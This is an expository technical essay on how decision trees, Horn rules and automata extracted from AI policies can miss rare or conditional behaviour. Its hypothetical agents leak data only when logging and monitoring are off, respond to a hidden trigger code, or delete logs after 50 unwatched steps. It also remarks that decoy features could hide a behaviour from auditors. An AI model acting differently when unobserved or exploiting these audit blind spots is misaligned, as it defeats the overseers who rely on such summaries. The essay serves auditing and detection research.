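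A greedy algorithm can also miss a behaviour that is common and fits in a tiny tree. Suppose the agent leaks when exactly one of logging and monitoring is off (exclusive-or). A tree with four leaves represents this rule exactly. At the root, half the combinations lead to a leak, so the impurity is 1. After a split on logging, half the combinations on each branch still lead to a leak, so the average impurity is still 1 and the gain is zero. The same is true of monitoring. Blanc and colleagues show that the gain is zero for every impurity measure of this kind. With n features, a greedy algorithm may build a tree with on the order of 2ⁿ leaves before it does better than random guessing.

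In a real sample, some irrelevant feature usually looks slightly useful by chance. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) describes how a greedy algorithm then puts that feature at the root. More data doesn't help much, because the sample must grow exponentially with the number of features, as *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves. By that paper's formula, with 101 features and 8 million random samples, a greedy tree's expected squared error is at least half that of a constant guess.

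*Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) adds decoy features that are weakly linked to the answer. The greedy tree uses up its depth on the decoys and does little better than chance, while an algorithm that looks ahead finds the real rule and is almost always right. Someone could presumably plant decoys to hide a behaviour from an auditor who uses greedy trees.

Looking ahead means judging a test by the tree that could grow beneath it, which takes more computation. Blanc and colleagues propose instead scoring a feature by how well small groups of features containing it predict the answer. Logging's score then reflects how well it predicts the answer together with monitoring. They prove that their algorithm's error comes close to that of the best tree of a given size. However, this error is an average over random inputs, so, as with the PAC guarantees, a tree can meet the guarantee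 and still omit the agent's trigger.

### Slanted boundaries

The lender's sloping boundary turned into a staircase because each rule could test only one balance. Standard decision trees also test one variable at a time. Suppose a policy moves a paddle up whenever the ball's height y is greater than the paddle's height x, with both heights spread evenly between 0 and 1. The boundary is the line y = x. A tree that approximates this line with 25 equal steps needs 50 leaves and agrees with the policy on 99 per cent of inputs. Reaching 99.9 per cent agreement takes 500 leaves. A typical rule moves the paddle up if the paddle is between 0.40 and 0.44 and the ball is above 0.42, and the comparison y > x, which explains all the rules, appears in none of them.

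Kohler and colleagues mapped a neural network's decisions in Pong and found slanted boundaries. On Atari games, they found that no tree with single-feature tests came close to the network's score, even with many nodes. VIPER's Pong tree, however, played perfectly with single-feature tests. This may be partly because its inputs already included the velocities of the ball and paddle. A tree given only positions must derive a velocity from the difference between two of them.

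### What pruning deletes

People prune trees to make them readable and to remove branches that fit noise. *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning* (2011) examines a method that tests each branch on a separate set of examples and replaces it with a leaf if this doesn't increase errors. The method therefore removes any branch that none of these examples reach. Ross Quinlan, who developed several of the standard tree algorithms, noted in 1987 that this may remove rare special cases. Suppose a tree already contains the 20-test path to the agent's code. A pruning set of 10,000 random requests would almost certainly not include the code, and the method would then remove the path.

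A minimum leaf size prevents such a path from forming. If every leaf must hold at least 50 examples, an auditor needs about 52 million random requests to expect 50 with the right code.

Ringer and Tokic compared three ways to prune a distilled policy, and each tends to remove rare behaviour. Cutting at a fixed depth removes the longest paths, which usually cover the fewest inputs. Cutting by impurity turns a node into a leaf when one action dominates there. If a share p of the cases at a node have a different action, their formula gives an impurity of about 2p, so this method deletes rarer exceptions sooner. Their best method cuts the least-visited nodes and then checks the reward.

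Checking a pruned tree by its average reward can be noisy. In one pruning run on a lunar-landing task, the tree averaged a reward of 138 with 116 leaves (spread 164) and 206 with 32 leaves (spread 91). The smaller tree may be better, since pruning can remove branches that fit noise. But when rewards vary this much, the average could easily fail to reveal the loss of a rare behaviour, even one that affects the reward.

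A good argument for pruning small leaves is that rules covering few examples are very prone to error. Holte, Acker and Porter showed this in 1989, according to *Research on Small Disjuncts*, and also showed that rare and exceptional cases end up in such rules. *Small Disjuncts* reports that in one dataset of votes, the smallest rules together covered 20 per cent of the correctly classified test cases but more than 90 per cent of the errors. So an auditor shouldn't simply trust a small leaf. But unlike somebody with a fixed dataset, she can query the model. Before deciding whether to delete the leaf, she can generate more inputs that satisfy its conditions, as Trepan does, and check whether the model behaves as the leaf predicts.

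### What recent distilled trees omit

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network that relieves overloaded lines in a simulated grid by choosing among 219 switching actions. They recorded only stressed states, in which at least one line carried more than 85 per cent of its limit. They capped the tree at 100 leaves, and it reached a depth of 18. The tree's action was the network's top choice in 78.3 per cent of test states and one of its top three in 99.9 per cent. The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because even a poor summary can score well on this kind of measure. For example, if an agent can only comply or refuse, any action a summary predicts is always one of the agent's top two.

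One of the tree's 100 leaves covers 89.6 per cent of the samples and always gives the same action. The network took 149 different actions in the recorded data, but 100 leaves can give at most 100, so the tree omits at least 49. Some of the omitted actions may be noise, because the researchers drew actions at random from the network's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. Others may be sensible responses to unusual faults, and the tree doesn't show which are which.

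The tree was also the better controller, keeping the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was not fully trained and sometimes picked poor actions at random, which the tree cannot do. An operator might therefore prefer the tree, but an auditor of the network should worry that the tree describes a different policy. The network relies mainly on how heavily the lines are loaded, while the tree relies mainly on how the grid's elements are connected. In one episode, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120 per cent of its limit.

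*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) judged a depth-seven tree mainly by whether it kept its balance for 1,000 steps, and deliberately treated agreement with the network as secondary. This is reasonable if the tree will replace the network as the controller, but it shows little about how the network behaves.

The drone study used much larger trees to match the network more closely. Increasing the depth from 15 to 20 raised the number of leaves in each drone's tree from about 1,800 to about 4,200, but raised fidelity only from 97.9 to 98.3 per cent. The choice of features affected fidelity much more than depth did. Trees that used only the 14 raw measurements had a fidelity of 78.2 per cent, and the higher figures came from adding features such as the distance to the nearest target. The remaining disagreements were concentrated, with 68 per cent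 occurring where a drone had at least three neighbours in range.

Nobody is likely to read 1,800 leaves, so Farooq and Iqbal recommend tracing only the paths that lead to likely collisions, which gives subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes. An auditor can do this if she knows which harm to look for and the distilled tree still contains the paths that lead to it.

### Richer tests and their cost

The obvious way to address the size limits is to allow more powerful tests. The trees in State and colleagues can test sums, such as whether two temperatures add up to less than 100 degrees. *Fourier Growth of Parity Decision Trees* (2021) defines trees in which one node can test the parity of any set of bits. The table gives the number of leaves in a tree that represents each behaviour exactly.

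| Behaviour | Tests of one bit | Tests of weighted sums | Tests of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request has the right 20-bit code | 21 | 2 | 21 |
| Two 10-bit fields match | 3,070 | 3 | 11 |
| An odd number of 20 bits are ones | 1,048,576 | 21 | 2 |

A tree that tests weighted sums can treat the two fields as numbers, subtract one from the other, and test whether the result is below, equal to or above zero. It can also compute parity by counting the ones and giving each of the 21 possible totals its own leaf. A tree that uses parity tests can check whether the fields differ at each of the 10 positions in turn.

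Trees that combine several conditions in each test have fewer leaves, but each test takes longer to read. Trepan's tests check whether "at least m of these n conditions hold", and Craven and Shavlik count such a test as n symbols. On data about protein-coding DNA, Trepan's tree had 10 tests and 36 symbols, while a standard tree fitted directly to the data had 155 tests and 155 symbols. Another algorithm with the same kind of test as Trepan produced 66 tests and 455 symbols, so richer tests can also make a summary longer. Symbol counts understate the work of reading. There are 125,970 ways to satisfy exactly 12 of 20 conditions, and a reader who wants to know whether a dangerous case is among them has to reason about the whole set.

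A richer test also doesn't supply the missing examples. A single "20 of 20" test can express the agent's code, but Trepan builds such tests step by step from the best single condition, and it has no condition to start from until its examples include the right code. Richer tests can also make a tree harder to verify, which is one reason Farooq and Iqbal kept to single-feature tests.

As a compromise, Kohler and colleagues added only tests of the difference between two features, which people can still understand as a distance or a speed. With 64 nodes, their trees matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games but failed on harder tasks such as Tennis and a simulated two-legged walker. The number of candidate tests grows with the square of the number of features. Seaquest has 172 features, which by their formula gives almost 30,000 candidates, and the program ran out of memory. They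 fixed this by removing features that stay constant, which left 54 features and about 3,000 candidates. This is harmless in a game where the constant features are fixed parts of the screen. In a laboratory that always keeps its logging on, the same step would remove the logging feature, and the tree could no longer express the condition for the leak.

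## What do Horn rules leave out?

Every test in a decision tree has a "no" branch, so a path can require something to be absent. The path to the example agent's leak does this twice, because it requires that logging is not on and that monitoring is not on. A Horn rule has no way to do this. Its conditions can only require facts to be present, and its conclusion is one fact or a contradiction:

p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ → q  or  p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ → ⊥

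The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so a rule that ends in ⊥ means that its conditions never all hold together.

This restriction makes Horn rules easy to reason with. A computer can find everything that follows from them by applying them repeatedly until no new fact appears. Blum and colleagues point out that this takes only polynomial time. For unrestricted rules, no known algorithm is fast in every case.

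### Closure under intersection

To describe a policy in Horn rules, an auditor can write each situation as the set of facts that are true in it, including what the agent does. For the defection, let l mean that logging is on, m that monitoring is on, and d that the agent leaks data. Four of the eight possible combinations occur. The agent does not leak in {l}, {m} and {l, m}, where at least one safeguard is on, but it leaks in {d}, where both are off.

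The limits of Horn rules come from one property, which is that the situations they allow are closed under intersection. If the rules allow two situations, they also allow the situation in which only the facts common to both are true. This is because if all of a rule's conditions hold in the intersection, they hold in both original situations. The conclusion then holds in both, and therefore in the intersection. If the conclusion is ⊥, the conditions never all hold in either original situation, so they cannot all hold in the intersection.

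Blum and colleagues, citing Dechter and Pearl (1992), note that the converse is also true. If a collection of situations is closed under intersection, some set of Horn rules allows exactly that collection. Every policy therefore has a unique tightest Horn description, called its Horn envelope, which allows exactly the policy's actual situations and those that intersection adds to them.

### What the envelopes keep and lose

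For the defection, the intersection of {l} and {m} is the empty set, in which logging and monitoring are both off and the agent does not leak. The agent never behaves like this, but any set of Horn rules that allows its actual behaviour must allow this too. No other intersection adds anything new, so the envelope allows five situations and excludes three: {l, d}, {m, d} and {l, m, d}. Two rules are enough to exclude these:

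- l ∧ d → ⊥ (it never leaks while logged)
- m ∧ d → ⊥ (it never leaks while monitored)

The envelope leaves out the rule that the agent always leaks (l) when neither m nor d is on. Without negated conditions, that rule becomes "at least one of l, m and d must be true", which is not a Horn rule because Horn rules can't have alternative conclusions.

For the exception, let h mean that the request is harmful, a that the user is authorised, and r that the agent refuses. The actual situations are the empty set, {a}, {h, a} and {h, r}. The intersection of {h, a} and {h, r} is {h}, in which the agent complies with a harmful request from an unauthorised user, the case it is supposed to prevent. The envelope keeps r → h (the agent refuses only harmful requests) and a ∧ r → ⊥ (it never refuses authorised users), but loses the requirement to refuse harmful requests from unauthorised users, so an agent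 that never refused anybody would satisfy both remaining rules.

Unlike a pruned tree, which can make false predictions, an envelope contains only rules that are true of the policy. An auditor could still be misled if she reads the two reassuring rules about leaks and stops there. A more careful reader could notice that the rule d → ⊥ is missing. The envelope is the strongest set of true Horn rules, so it would include that rule if the agent never leaked. The agent must therefore leak in some situation, and the other two rules exclude every situation except the one in which both safeguards are off. If the agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances, this reader has recovered the lost rule.

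This reasoning works only if she knows that no rule is missing from her summary, and even then it can fail. Suppose one agent leaks when exactly one of logging and monitoring is off, and another leaks unless both are on. When both are off, only the second agent leaks. But the two agents have the same envelope, the single rule l ∧ m ∧ d → ⊥, so she can't tell from it which agent she has.

With the rare trigger, by contrast, the auditor can learn from Horn rules which code could make the agent drop all its rules, but not that the code always does so. Let u mean that the agent drops all its rules, and suppose that at least one bit of the code k is 0, as is true of all but one of the 1,048,576 codes. Intersection then adds one situation, in which the request carries k and the agent doesn't drop its rules. The envelope keeps a rule for every bit, such as "if it drops its rules, bit 3 is 1" or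 "it never drops its rules while bit 4 is 1", and together these identify the code. But if her random sample misses k, as it almost certainly will, the rule she gets is u → ⊥, "it never drops its rules".

### Naming the opposite

Suppose the auditor records "logging off" (l′) and "monitoring off" (m′) instead of "logging on" and "monitoring on". The agent's four situations become {m′}, {l′}, the empty set and {l′, m′, d}. These are already closed under intersection, so the envelope is exact, and the rule it had lost is now an ordinary Horn rule:

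l′ ∧ m′ → d

The agent and the number of features are the same, so the earlier summary left out the leak only because the switches were named after their "on" position. Renaming a feature also lets the rules express the exception. If the vocabulary has "unauthorised" instead of "authorised", the duty to refuse becomes "if the request is harmful and the user is unauthorised, it refuses".

To choose the right names, the auditor has to know whether each condition requires its feature to be on or off. For the trigger, she would have to reverse the bits that are 0 in k, so she would already need to know k. For the agent that leaks when exactly one safeguard is off, no choice of names works, because the rules must test both for each safeguard being on and for it being off. The general solution is to include both names for every feature. A negated condition can then use the opposite name, and a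 rule that concludes with several alternatives can keep one and move the opposites of the rest into its conditions.

Adding a variable for the opposite of each feature doubles the number of variables from n to 2n and creates meaningless combinations, such as logging that is both on and off. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (ten Cate, 2026) uses the same device to remove negation from formulas, and has to add two guards that fix the output whenever a feature and its opposite are both true or both false. The Horn rule l ∧ l′ → ⊥ excludes the first case, but no Horn rule excludes the second, because that would require "l or l′" and a Horn rule can't conclude that one of several alternatives holds. When logging and monitoring each have both variables, the envelope of the defection adds five situations to the four real ones. The auditor can safely ignore these five,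 because in each of them at least one switch is neither on nor off.

The summary can also become much longer. Suppose the agent acts when an odd number of 20 bits are ones. With one name per bit, the envelope of this policy contains only the rule that the agent does not act when all 20 bits are ones. With two names per bit, one for each value, Horn rules can describe the policy exactly, but it takes 1,048,576 of them, because changing any bit changes the decision and so each rule must specify all 20. A decision tree needs the same number of leaves for the same reason.

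### Why the classical learner may never stop

In 1992, Angluin and two colleagues published an algorithm that learns Horn rules from membership and equivalence queries. A membership query here checks whether the model ever produces a given situation. The algorithm starts with no rules. If an equivalence query returns a situation that the model never produces, the algorithm adds rules that exclude it. If the query returns a situation that the model does produce, the algorithm deletes the rules that exclude it.

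The algorithm works if the policy is exactly Horn. For the defection, with the switches named after their "on" position, it can run forever. Suppose the oracle first returns the empty set, which the agent never produces. The learner adds every rule that would exclude it: "logging is always on", "monitoring is always on", "the agent always leaks" and a contradiction. The oracle then returns {l}, and the learner keeps only "logging is always on". Next the oracle returns {m}, and the learner deletes that rule too, which leaves it with no rules. The oracle can then return the empty set again. Blum and colleagues use a cycle of this kind, with three counterexamples, to prove that the algorithm may not terminate.

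Their own learner avoids the cycle by remembering the examples. After each counterexample, it does the following:

1. If the model really produces the situation, the learner stores it as a positive example.
2. Otherwise, the situation is a negative example, and the learner compares it with the negatives it has already stored. It looks for one whose intersection with the new example is smaller than the stored one, is also something the model never produces, and is not already set aside. If it finds one, it replaces the stored negative with the intersection, which gives a rule with fewer conditions. If not, it adds the new example to the list.
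3. It checks whether any stored negative is exactly the intersection of the positives that contain it. No true Horn rule can exclude such a situation, so the learner sets it aside.
4. It rebuilds its rules. For each remaining negative, it writes a rule whose conditions are the facts in that negative. The conclusion is every fact shared by all the positives that contain it, or ⊥ if there are none. For each situation it has set aside, it writes a non-Horn rule that excludes that situation and no other.

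The table shows one possible run on the defection.

| Counterexample | Does the agent do this? | The learner's hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | No | Nothing is possible |
| {l} | Yes | Logging is always on |
| {m} | Yes | At least one of l, m and d is true (it sets the empty set aside) |
| {l, m, d} | No | As above, and l ∧ m ∧ d → ⊥ |
| {l, d} | No | At least one of l, m and d is true, and l ∧ d → ⊥ |
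| {m, d} | No | As above, and m ∧ d → ⊥ |

The oracle accepts this hypothesis, and the learner returns the two Horn rules. The remaining rule, that at least one of l, m and d is true, covers leaking when neither safeguard is on. The learner has had this rule since the third counterexample and omits it only because the answer may contain only Horn rules. An auditor could also ask for the situations the learner set aside.

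### How many queries it takes

Let n be the number of variables, e the number of rules in the envelope and s the number of situations that intersection adds. Blum and colleagues prove that their learner needs at most

- (2n + 1)(e + s) equivalence queries
- (n + 1)(e + s)² membership queries

For the defection, n is 3, e is 2 and s is 1, so the limits are 21 and 36. The run above took seven equivalence queries, including the one the oracle accepted, and two membership queries. If the policy is exactly Horn, s is zero and the limits grow at the same rate as those of the classical learner. For the policy about an odd number of ones, s is over a million, and the limit on equivalence queries is about 45 million.

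Dechter and Pearl, whom Blum and colleagues quote, advise using Horn approximations only when intersection adds few situations compared with the number that occur. This advice suits an overall description, but a safety auditor can't rely on it. For the agent's trigger, intersection adds one situation to more than a million, so the approximation looks almost perfect. But the code does nothing in the added situation, and because the envelope allows that situation, it omits the rule that the code always works.

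The dependence on s is hard to avoid. Blum and colleagues prove that learning envelopes is at least as hard as learning any policy in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of rules whose conclusions may contain alternatives. Every policy over true-or-false features can be written in CNF, and they describe learning such policies as a known hard problem.

The proof adds an opposite for every variable in a CNF policy, so that a rule such as "if p, then q or t" becomes p ∧ q′ ∧ t′ → ⊥, which is Horn. The envelope of the translated policy contains enough information to recover the original. A fast algorithm for learning envelopes could therefore learn every CNF policy quickly. Someone would run it on the translated policy and use the original to answer its queries. The answer to a query about a meaningless combination, such as p and p′ together, would be "no", and any other query would translate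 directly. So an auditor who adds opposite names to make everything expressible does not make the learning problem any easier.

### Checking that no rule is missing

An auditor might instead calculate the envelope from a list of the situations that a model produces. In 2023, Blum and colleagues called it an open question whether an algorithm can always do this in time polynomial in the size of the list and the result. Babin's *Completeness of Canonical Closure Representations Is coNP-Complete* (2026) proves that no algorithm can unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found the main proof, and Babin checked it.

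It is hard to know when to stop adding rules. Babin shows that deciding whether a set of Horn rules, all true of a given list of situations, is the full envelope is coNP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm that a proposed rule is missing, but no known algorithm always finds a missing rule quickly. This remains true even when every rule has at most three conditions and no chain of rules leads back to its starting point.

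The result matters to the careful reader who noticed that "it never leaks" was missing from the envelope and concluded that the agent must leak somewhere. She was assuming that the envelope was complete. She can check this by hand when there are three facts, but there may be no practical way to check it when there are hundreds, and the rule might be missing only because nobody found it.

### An early test on language models

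Blum and colleagues ran an adapted Horn learner on four language models, the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The task was much like the one Ozaki and colleagues later used to extract trees. Each model chose "he" or "she" to fill the blank in sentences of the form "___ was born [period] in [continent] and is a [occupation]". The learner used 26 variables: five for periods, nine for places, ten for occupations and two for gender. The researchers replaced equivalence queries with random batches of examples, stopped the learner after 50, 100 or 200 of these queries, and ran each version ten times per model.

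With 200 queries, five rules appeared in all ten runs for all four models. One was nurse ∧ male → ⊥, which means the model does not choose "he" for a nurse. The other four ruled out "she" for priests, mathematicians, footballers and bankers. Depending on the number of queries, a run took about 1, 3 or 13 hours for the smaller models and 2, 5 or 15 hours for the larger ones.

Narrower rules were harder to find. With 200 queries, the smaller BERT model also yielded rules against "he" for dancers in South America, Europe and North America, but each appeared in only seven or eight of the ten runs. With 100 queries, none appeared that often. Someone who stopped at 100 queries would have found the broad stereotypes but little evidence of the regional ones.

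The results also include an exception that Horn rules can express. In all ten runs, the larger BERT model yielded the rule lawyer ∧ female → Australia, meaning it chose "she" for a lawyer only if the place was Australia. This works because Australia is the only exception and the vocabulary has a word for it. If the model had also chosen "she" for lawyers in Asia, the conclusion would have been "Australia or Asia", which is not Horn. The envelope would then have omitted the rule unless the vocabulary had a word for "not in Asia".

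The template produces only 660 different sentences, including those that leave an attribute unknown, so here too the researchers could have tested every one.

### Later rules from larger models

Later work has mostly used if-then rules without the Horn restriction. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, planted behaviours in five GPT and Llama models by adding an instruction whenever a topic met some condition. Each model had scored the topics from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common or how positive they were. The extracted rules test whether a score is above or below some value, so they can also express the opposite of every condition, which avoids the naming problem.

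The table covers 14 pairs, each made up of a planted condition and a property of the answer that it affected. It gives the share of pairs for which the top-ranked rule matched the planted condition exactly, averaged over the models. RuleFit is an established method, and RuleSHAP is Sovrano's improvement on it.

| Planted condition | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| One score below a limit | 40% | 67% |
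| Limits on two scores together | 32% | 72% |
| Includes a score of exactly 1, 3 or 5 | 27% | 40% |

Decision trees never matched one of these conditions exactly. The scores of 1, 3 and 5 are difficult because no single range contains them without also containing 2 and 4, so a method has to find several rules and combine them. The test otherwise favoured the methods, because Sovrano built the conditions from the same 11 scores they used. Even so, RuleSHAP produced between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, so in practice an auditor would see only those near the top of the ranking.

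The ranking can also hide rare behaviour. RuleFit multiplies a rule's weight by a factor that depends on the share of cases the rule covers. When that share is small, the factor is roughly its square root, so a rule covering one case in 10,000 keeps about a hundredth of its weight. Sovrano removed this factor because a planted behaviour may affect only a few cases, but the sample still has to include some of them.

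Other researchers have tied rules to individual neurons. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) found 1,749 neurons that affected a model's behaviour. For 399 of them, they found a rule that predicted well when intervening on the neuron would change the result in new cases.

### Rules with exceptions

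Logic programmers have a standard way to state exceptions. A default rule holds unless there is information to the contrary, as in "it refuses harmful requests, unless the user is authorised". One way to implement this is negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the rules and known facts give no way to prove it. The agent's exception then takes one line:

refuse if harmful and not authorised

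The defection is just as short: "leak if not logged and not monitored". Neither needs a second name for any feature.

However, with default rules, a new fact can cancel an old conclusion. Whatever follows from some of the Horn rules in a summary also follows from the whole summary, so an auditor can trust a conclusion after reading only the rules that lead to it. If the summary uses default rules, she also has to check the rest for exceptions. Some sets of default rules also allow more than one outcome. For example, if the agent logs a request unless it blocks it, and blocks it unless it logs it, either action is consistent with the rules.

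Negation as failure also treats missing information as a "no". Under the rule "comply if not harmful", a request that nobody has classified counts as harmless. An auditor who applies the rule to incomplete records can't tell a safe request from an unchecked one.

A statement that lists its exceptions is also much more useful for an audit than one that doesn't, though somebody has to find the exceptions first. A single counterexample can disprove "The model refuses harmful requests unless the user is authorised", whereas "The model normally refuses harmful requests" rules out very little because it remains true however many exceptions there are.

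Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, wrote rules for features in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Features are patterns in the model's internal activations that respond to particular kinds of text. One feature responds to "com" after "://", so it seems to detect the ends of web addresses, but it responds more weakly if the word "twitter" appears in the text. A search can easily miss suppressing words like this, because the usual way to interpret a feature is to look at the texts that activate it most strongly, and those texts are unlikely to contain them.

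Friedman and colleagues found such exceptions by searching the model's weights for words that draw attention away from the triggering word and reduce the response. Their estimates of the share of features with such exceptions range from over a quarter to a majority. In ordinary text, between 5 and 25 per cent of the examples that matched a feature's main rule also contained a suppressing word. To check that the word was the cause, they added copies of it to the start of other texts that matched the rule, and the response fell further with each copy.

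## What do automata leave out?

A decision tree or a set of Horn rules describes what a model does in one situation at a time. But when an agent runs commands or serves customers, its next action can depend on something that happened a hundred steps earlier. A finite automaton accounts for this by moving between states, each of which stores some information about earlier steps.

Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* defines an automaton by four parts: a finite set of states, an initial state, a function that gives the action in each state, and a function that gives the next state from the current state and the latest input. Computer scientists call this a Moore machine. In Neyman's games, the inputs are the other players' moves. For an agent, the inputs are the messages it receives.

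Suppose the example agent gets a message whenever somebody turns logging or monitoring on or off. It has to remember whether each is currently on, so an automaton needs four states to represent its defection, and the action in one of them is "leak". An automaton that reads the 20-bit code one bit at a time needs 22 states: one for each number of correct bits so far, from 0 to 20, and one for any code that contains a mistake.

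An automaton can represent some behaviours much more compactly than a decision tree. A tree needs 1,048,576 leaves to tell whether an odd number of 20 bits are ones, but an automaton needs only two states, because it only has to record whether the count so far is odd or even. Other behaviours still require many states. For example, an automaton that checks whether two 10-bit fields match needs at least 1,024 states if it reads one field before the other, because it must store the whole first field.

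### Counting takes states

Two histories can share a state only if the agent would behave identically after both, whatever happens next. According to Neyman, the smallest automaton for a strategy therefore has exactly as many states as the strategy has different continuations.

Suppose an agent receives the same input at every step, behaves well for N − 1 steps, and first defects at step N. Any automaton that reproduces this needs at least N states. If it had fewer, it would be in the same state at two of the first N steps, i and j, with i before j. Since the inputs never change, it would do the same things from step i onward as from step j onward. It defects N − j steps after step j, so it would also defect N − j steps after step i, which is before step N, when the agent is still behaving well.

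An automaton for an agent that deletes its logs after 50 clean steps therefore needs at least 51 states. The proof doesn't apply if each message includes a time or a step number, because the automaton can then read the count from the message instead of storing it in its states.

No finite automaton can compare two counts that have no upper limit. Suppose an agent leaks data whenever no supervisor is connected, which is whenever there have been as many logouts as logins. Suppose also that one history has i logins and another has j, where j is larger. After i logouts, the agent leaks in the first history but not in the second, where j − i supervisors are still connected. The automaton must therefore be in different states after i logins and after j logins. This holds for every such pair of numbers, so the automaton needs infinitely many states. If at most three supervisors can be connected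 at once, four states are enough, but that automaton has no state for a fourth supervisor.

Neyman used limits of this kind to explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. If the players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, both will defect in round 100, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Cooperating in round 99 then earns no reward in round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning leads them to defect in every earlier round.

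In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman showed that fully rational players can cooperate in this game if there are limits, "possibly very large", on the complexity of their strategies. The counting proof gives a simple case. Suppose each player has at most 99 states, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. This strategy takes only two states. A player would gain by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in round 100, but that takes 100 states. With 99 states, a player can start defecting no later than round 99, which earns one extra point in that round but loses at least two in the next, so neither player gains by switching.

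A later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, covers players with at least as many states as there are rounds. These players can still come close to full cooperation in a long game if at least one player's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds.

An auditor who limits the size of her automaton faces the same counting problem. If she allows 99 states and the agent first defects at step 100, with the same input at every step, the automaton must show it defecting too early or never. But her limit applies only to the summary, not the agent. The players in Neyman's game can't count to the last round, whereas an agent that can reread its whole conversation may have no trouble counting.

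### Extraction by asking questions

In 1987, Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from membership and equivalence queries. It keeps a table in which each row is a sequence of inputs, each column is a possible continuation, and each cell records the model's answer to the sequence followed by the continuation. L* treats sequences with identical rows as one state until a counterexample supplies a continuation for which the model's answers differ.

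In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) applied L* to recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a list of internal numbers after each. To look for counterexamples, they divided the possible values of these numbers into regions and built a second automaton with each region as a state. When the two automata classify an input differently, at least one of them doesn't match the network, and running the network on that input shows which.

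They tested the method on networks trained to recognise balanced brackets, which is another form of the supervisor problem. Every automaton that L* produced was correct up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. Within 400 seconds the automata reached depth 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98 per cent of the training sequences, even though these went down to depth 11. When the counterexamples came from random sampling instead, the automata reached only depth 2 or 3.

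Looking inside the network also exposed mistakes that ordinary tests had missed. One network, trained to recognize email addresses, had correctly classified 40,000 training sequences and 2,000 test sequences. Within seconds, the method showed that this network accepted strings with no @ sign, while random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Still, Weiss and colleagues point out that agreement between the two automata does not prove that either is equivalent to the network.

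Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted the method to small transformers. When a transformer had learned its task well, they usually recovered exactly the intended automaton. They also trained some transformers only on valid sequences. These never learned the state for sequences that no continuation can make valid, and three of the extracted automata were the intended ones without that state. The automata revealed a gap that tests on valid sequences alone would have missed, because a model without that state still gives the right answer on every valid sequence.

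Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, first approximated the transformer with a machine that has continuous states, like a recurrent network, and then ran L* on the approximation. Adriaensen and Maene object that the resulting automaton reflects the approximation's states instead of the transformer's.

Query methods work less well on models that have learned their task imperfectly. In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) compared L*, a query method, with clustering, which groups similar internal states, on 3,600 recurrent networks. When they stopped training early, L* produced an automaton with more than 100 states for one grammar that needs only three, while clustering stayed close to the intended number. They prefer clustering because it is more stable. An auditor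 should be less sure of that preference, because a half-trained network does not follow the intended grammar, and an automaton close to the intended size may omit the network's mistakes. But L* did not reliably capture those mistakes better, since many of its automata did no better than chance on bracket languages.

### Extraction from recorded runs

An agent built on a language model may need a whole run with many tool calls to answer one query. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) work from traces, which are records of past runs, instead of querying the agent. Traces contain only things the agent did, and the paper cites Gold's 1967 proof that such examples are not enough, in general, to identify the process that produced them. Cho and colleagues therefore aim only for an automaton that shows which kinds of message follow which.

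An invented example shows what information the method can lose. An agent maintains a server, running a command and receiving the result in each step. After 50 steps in which no result contains a warning, it deletes the logs.

1. **It maps each message to a symbol.** If the message calls a tool, the symbol is the tool's name. Otherwise it is an action label or command word, or failing that, the sender's role and the type of content. If the agent does everything through one tool called "bash", deleting the logs gets the same symbol as listing files, and the deed disappears. The results all become "tool:text" with or without a warning, so the condition disappears too. Suppose, though, that deletion has its own tool and therefore its own symbol, "delete_logs".
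2. **It builds a prefix tree.** Every distinct beginning of a run gets its own state. The tree preserves the count, because "delete_logs" follows only the fiftieth result.
3. **It merges all states that the same symbol leads to.** The 50 separate "tool:text" states become one, with one arrow back to "bash" and another to "delete_logs". The automaton now has four states, one for each symbol and one for the start, and the count is gone.
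4. **It drops every transition that occurs only once in all the traces, unless it is the only way out of its state.** If no other recorded run lasted 50 clean steps, the arrow to "delete_logs" disappears.

After the merge, the automaton allows the agent to delete the logs after any result, even the first. In this run, 49 of the 50 results led to another command and one led to the deletion, so the estimated chance of deletion at each step is 2 per cent. An agent with that chance would delete the logs within ten steps in about 18 per cent of runs, but the real agent never deletes them that early. An auditor using the automaton would see an agent that occasionally deletes logs at random, and might well look for a bug instead of a condition that triggers the deletion.

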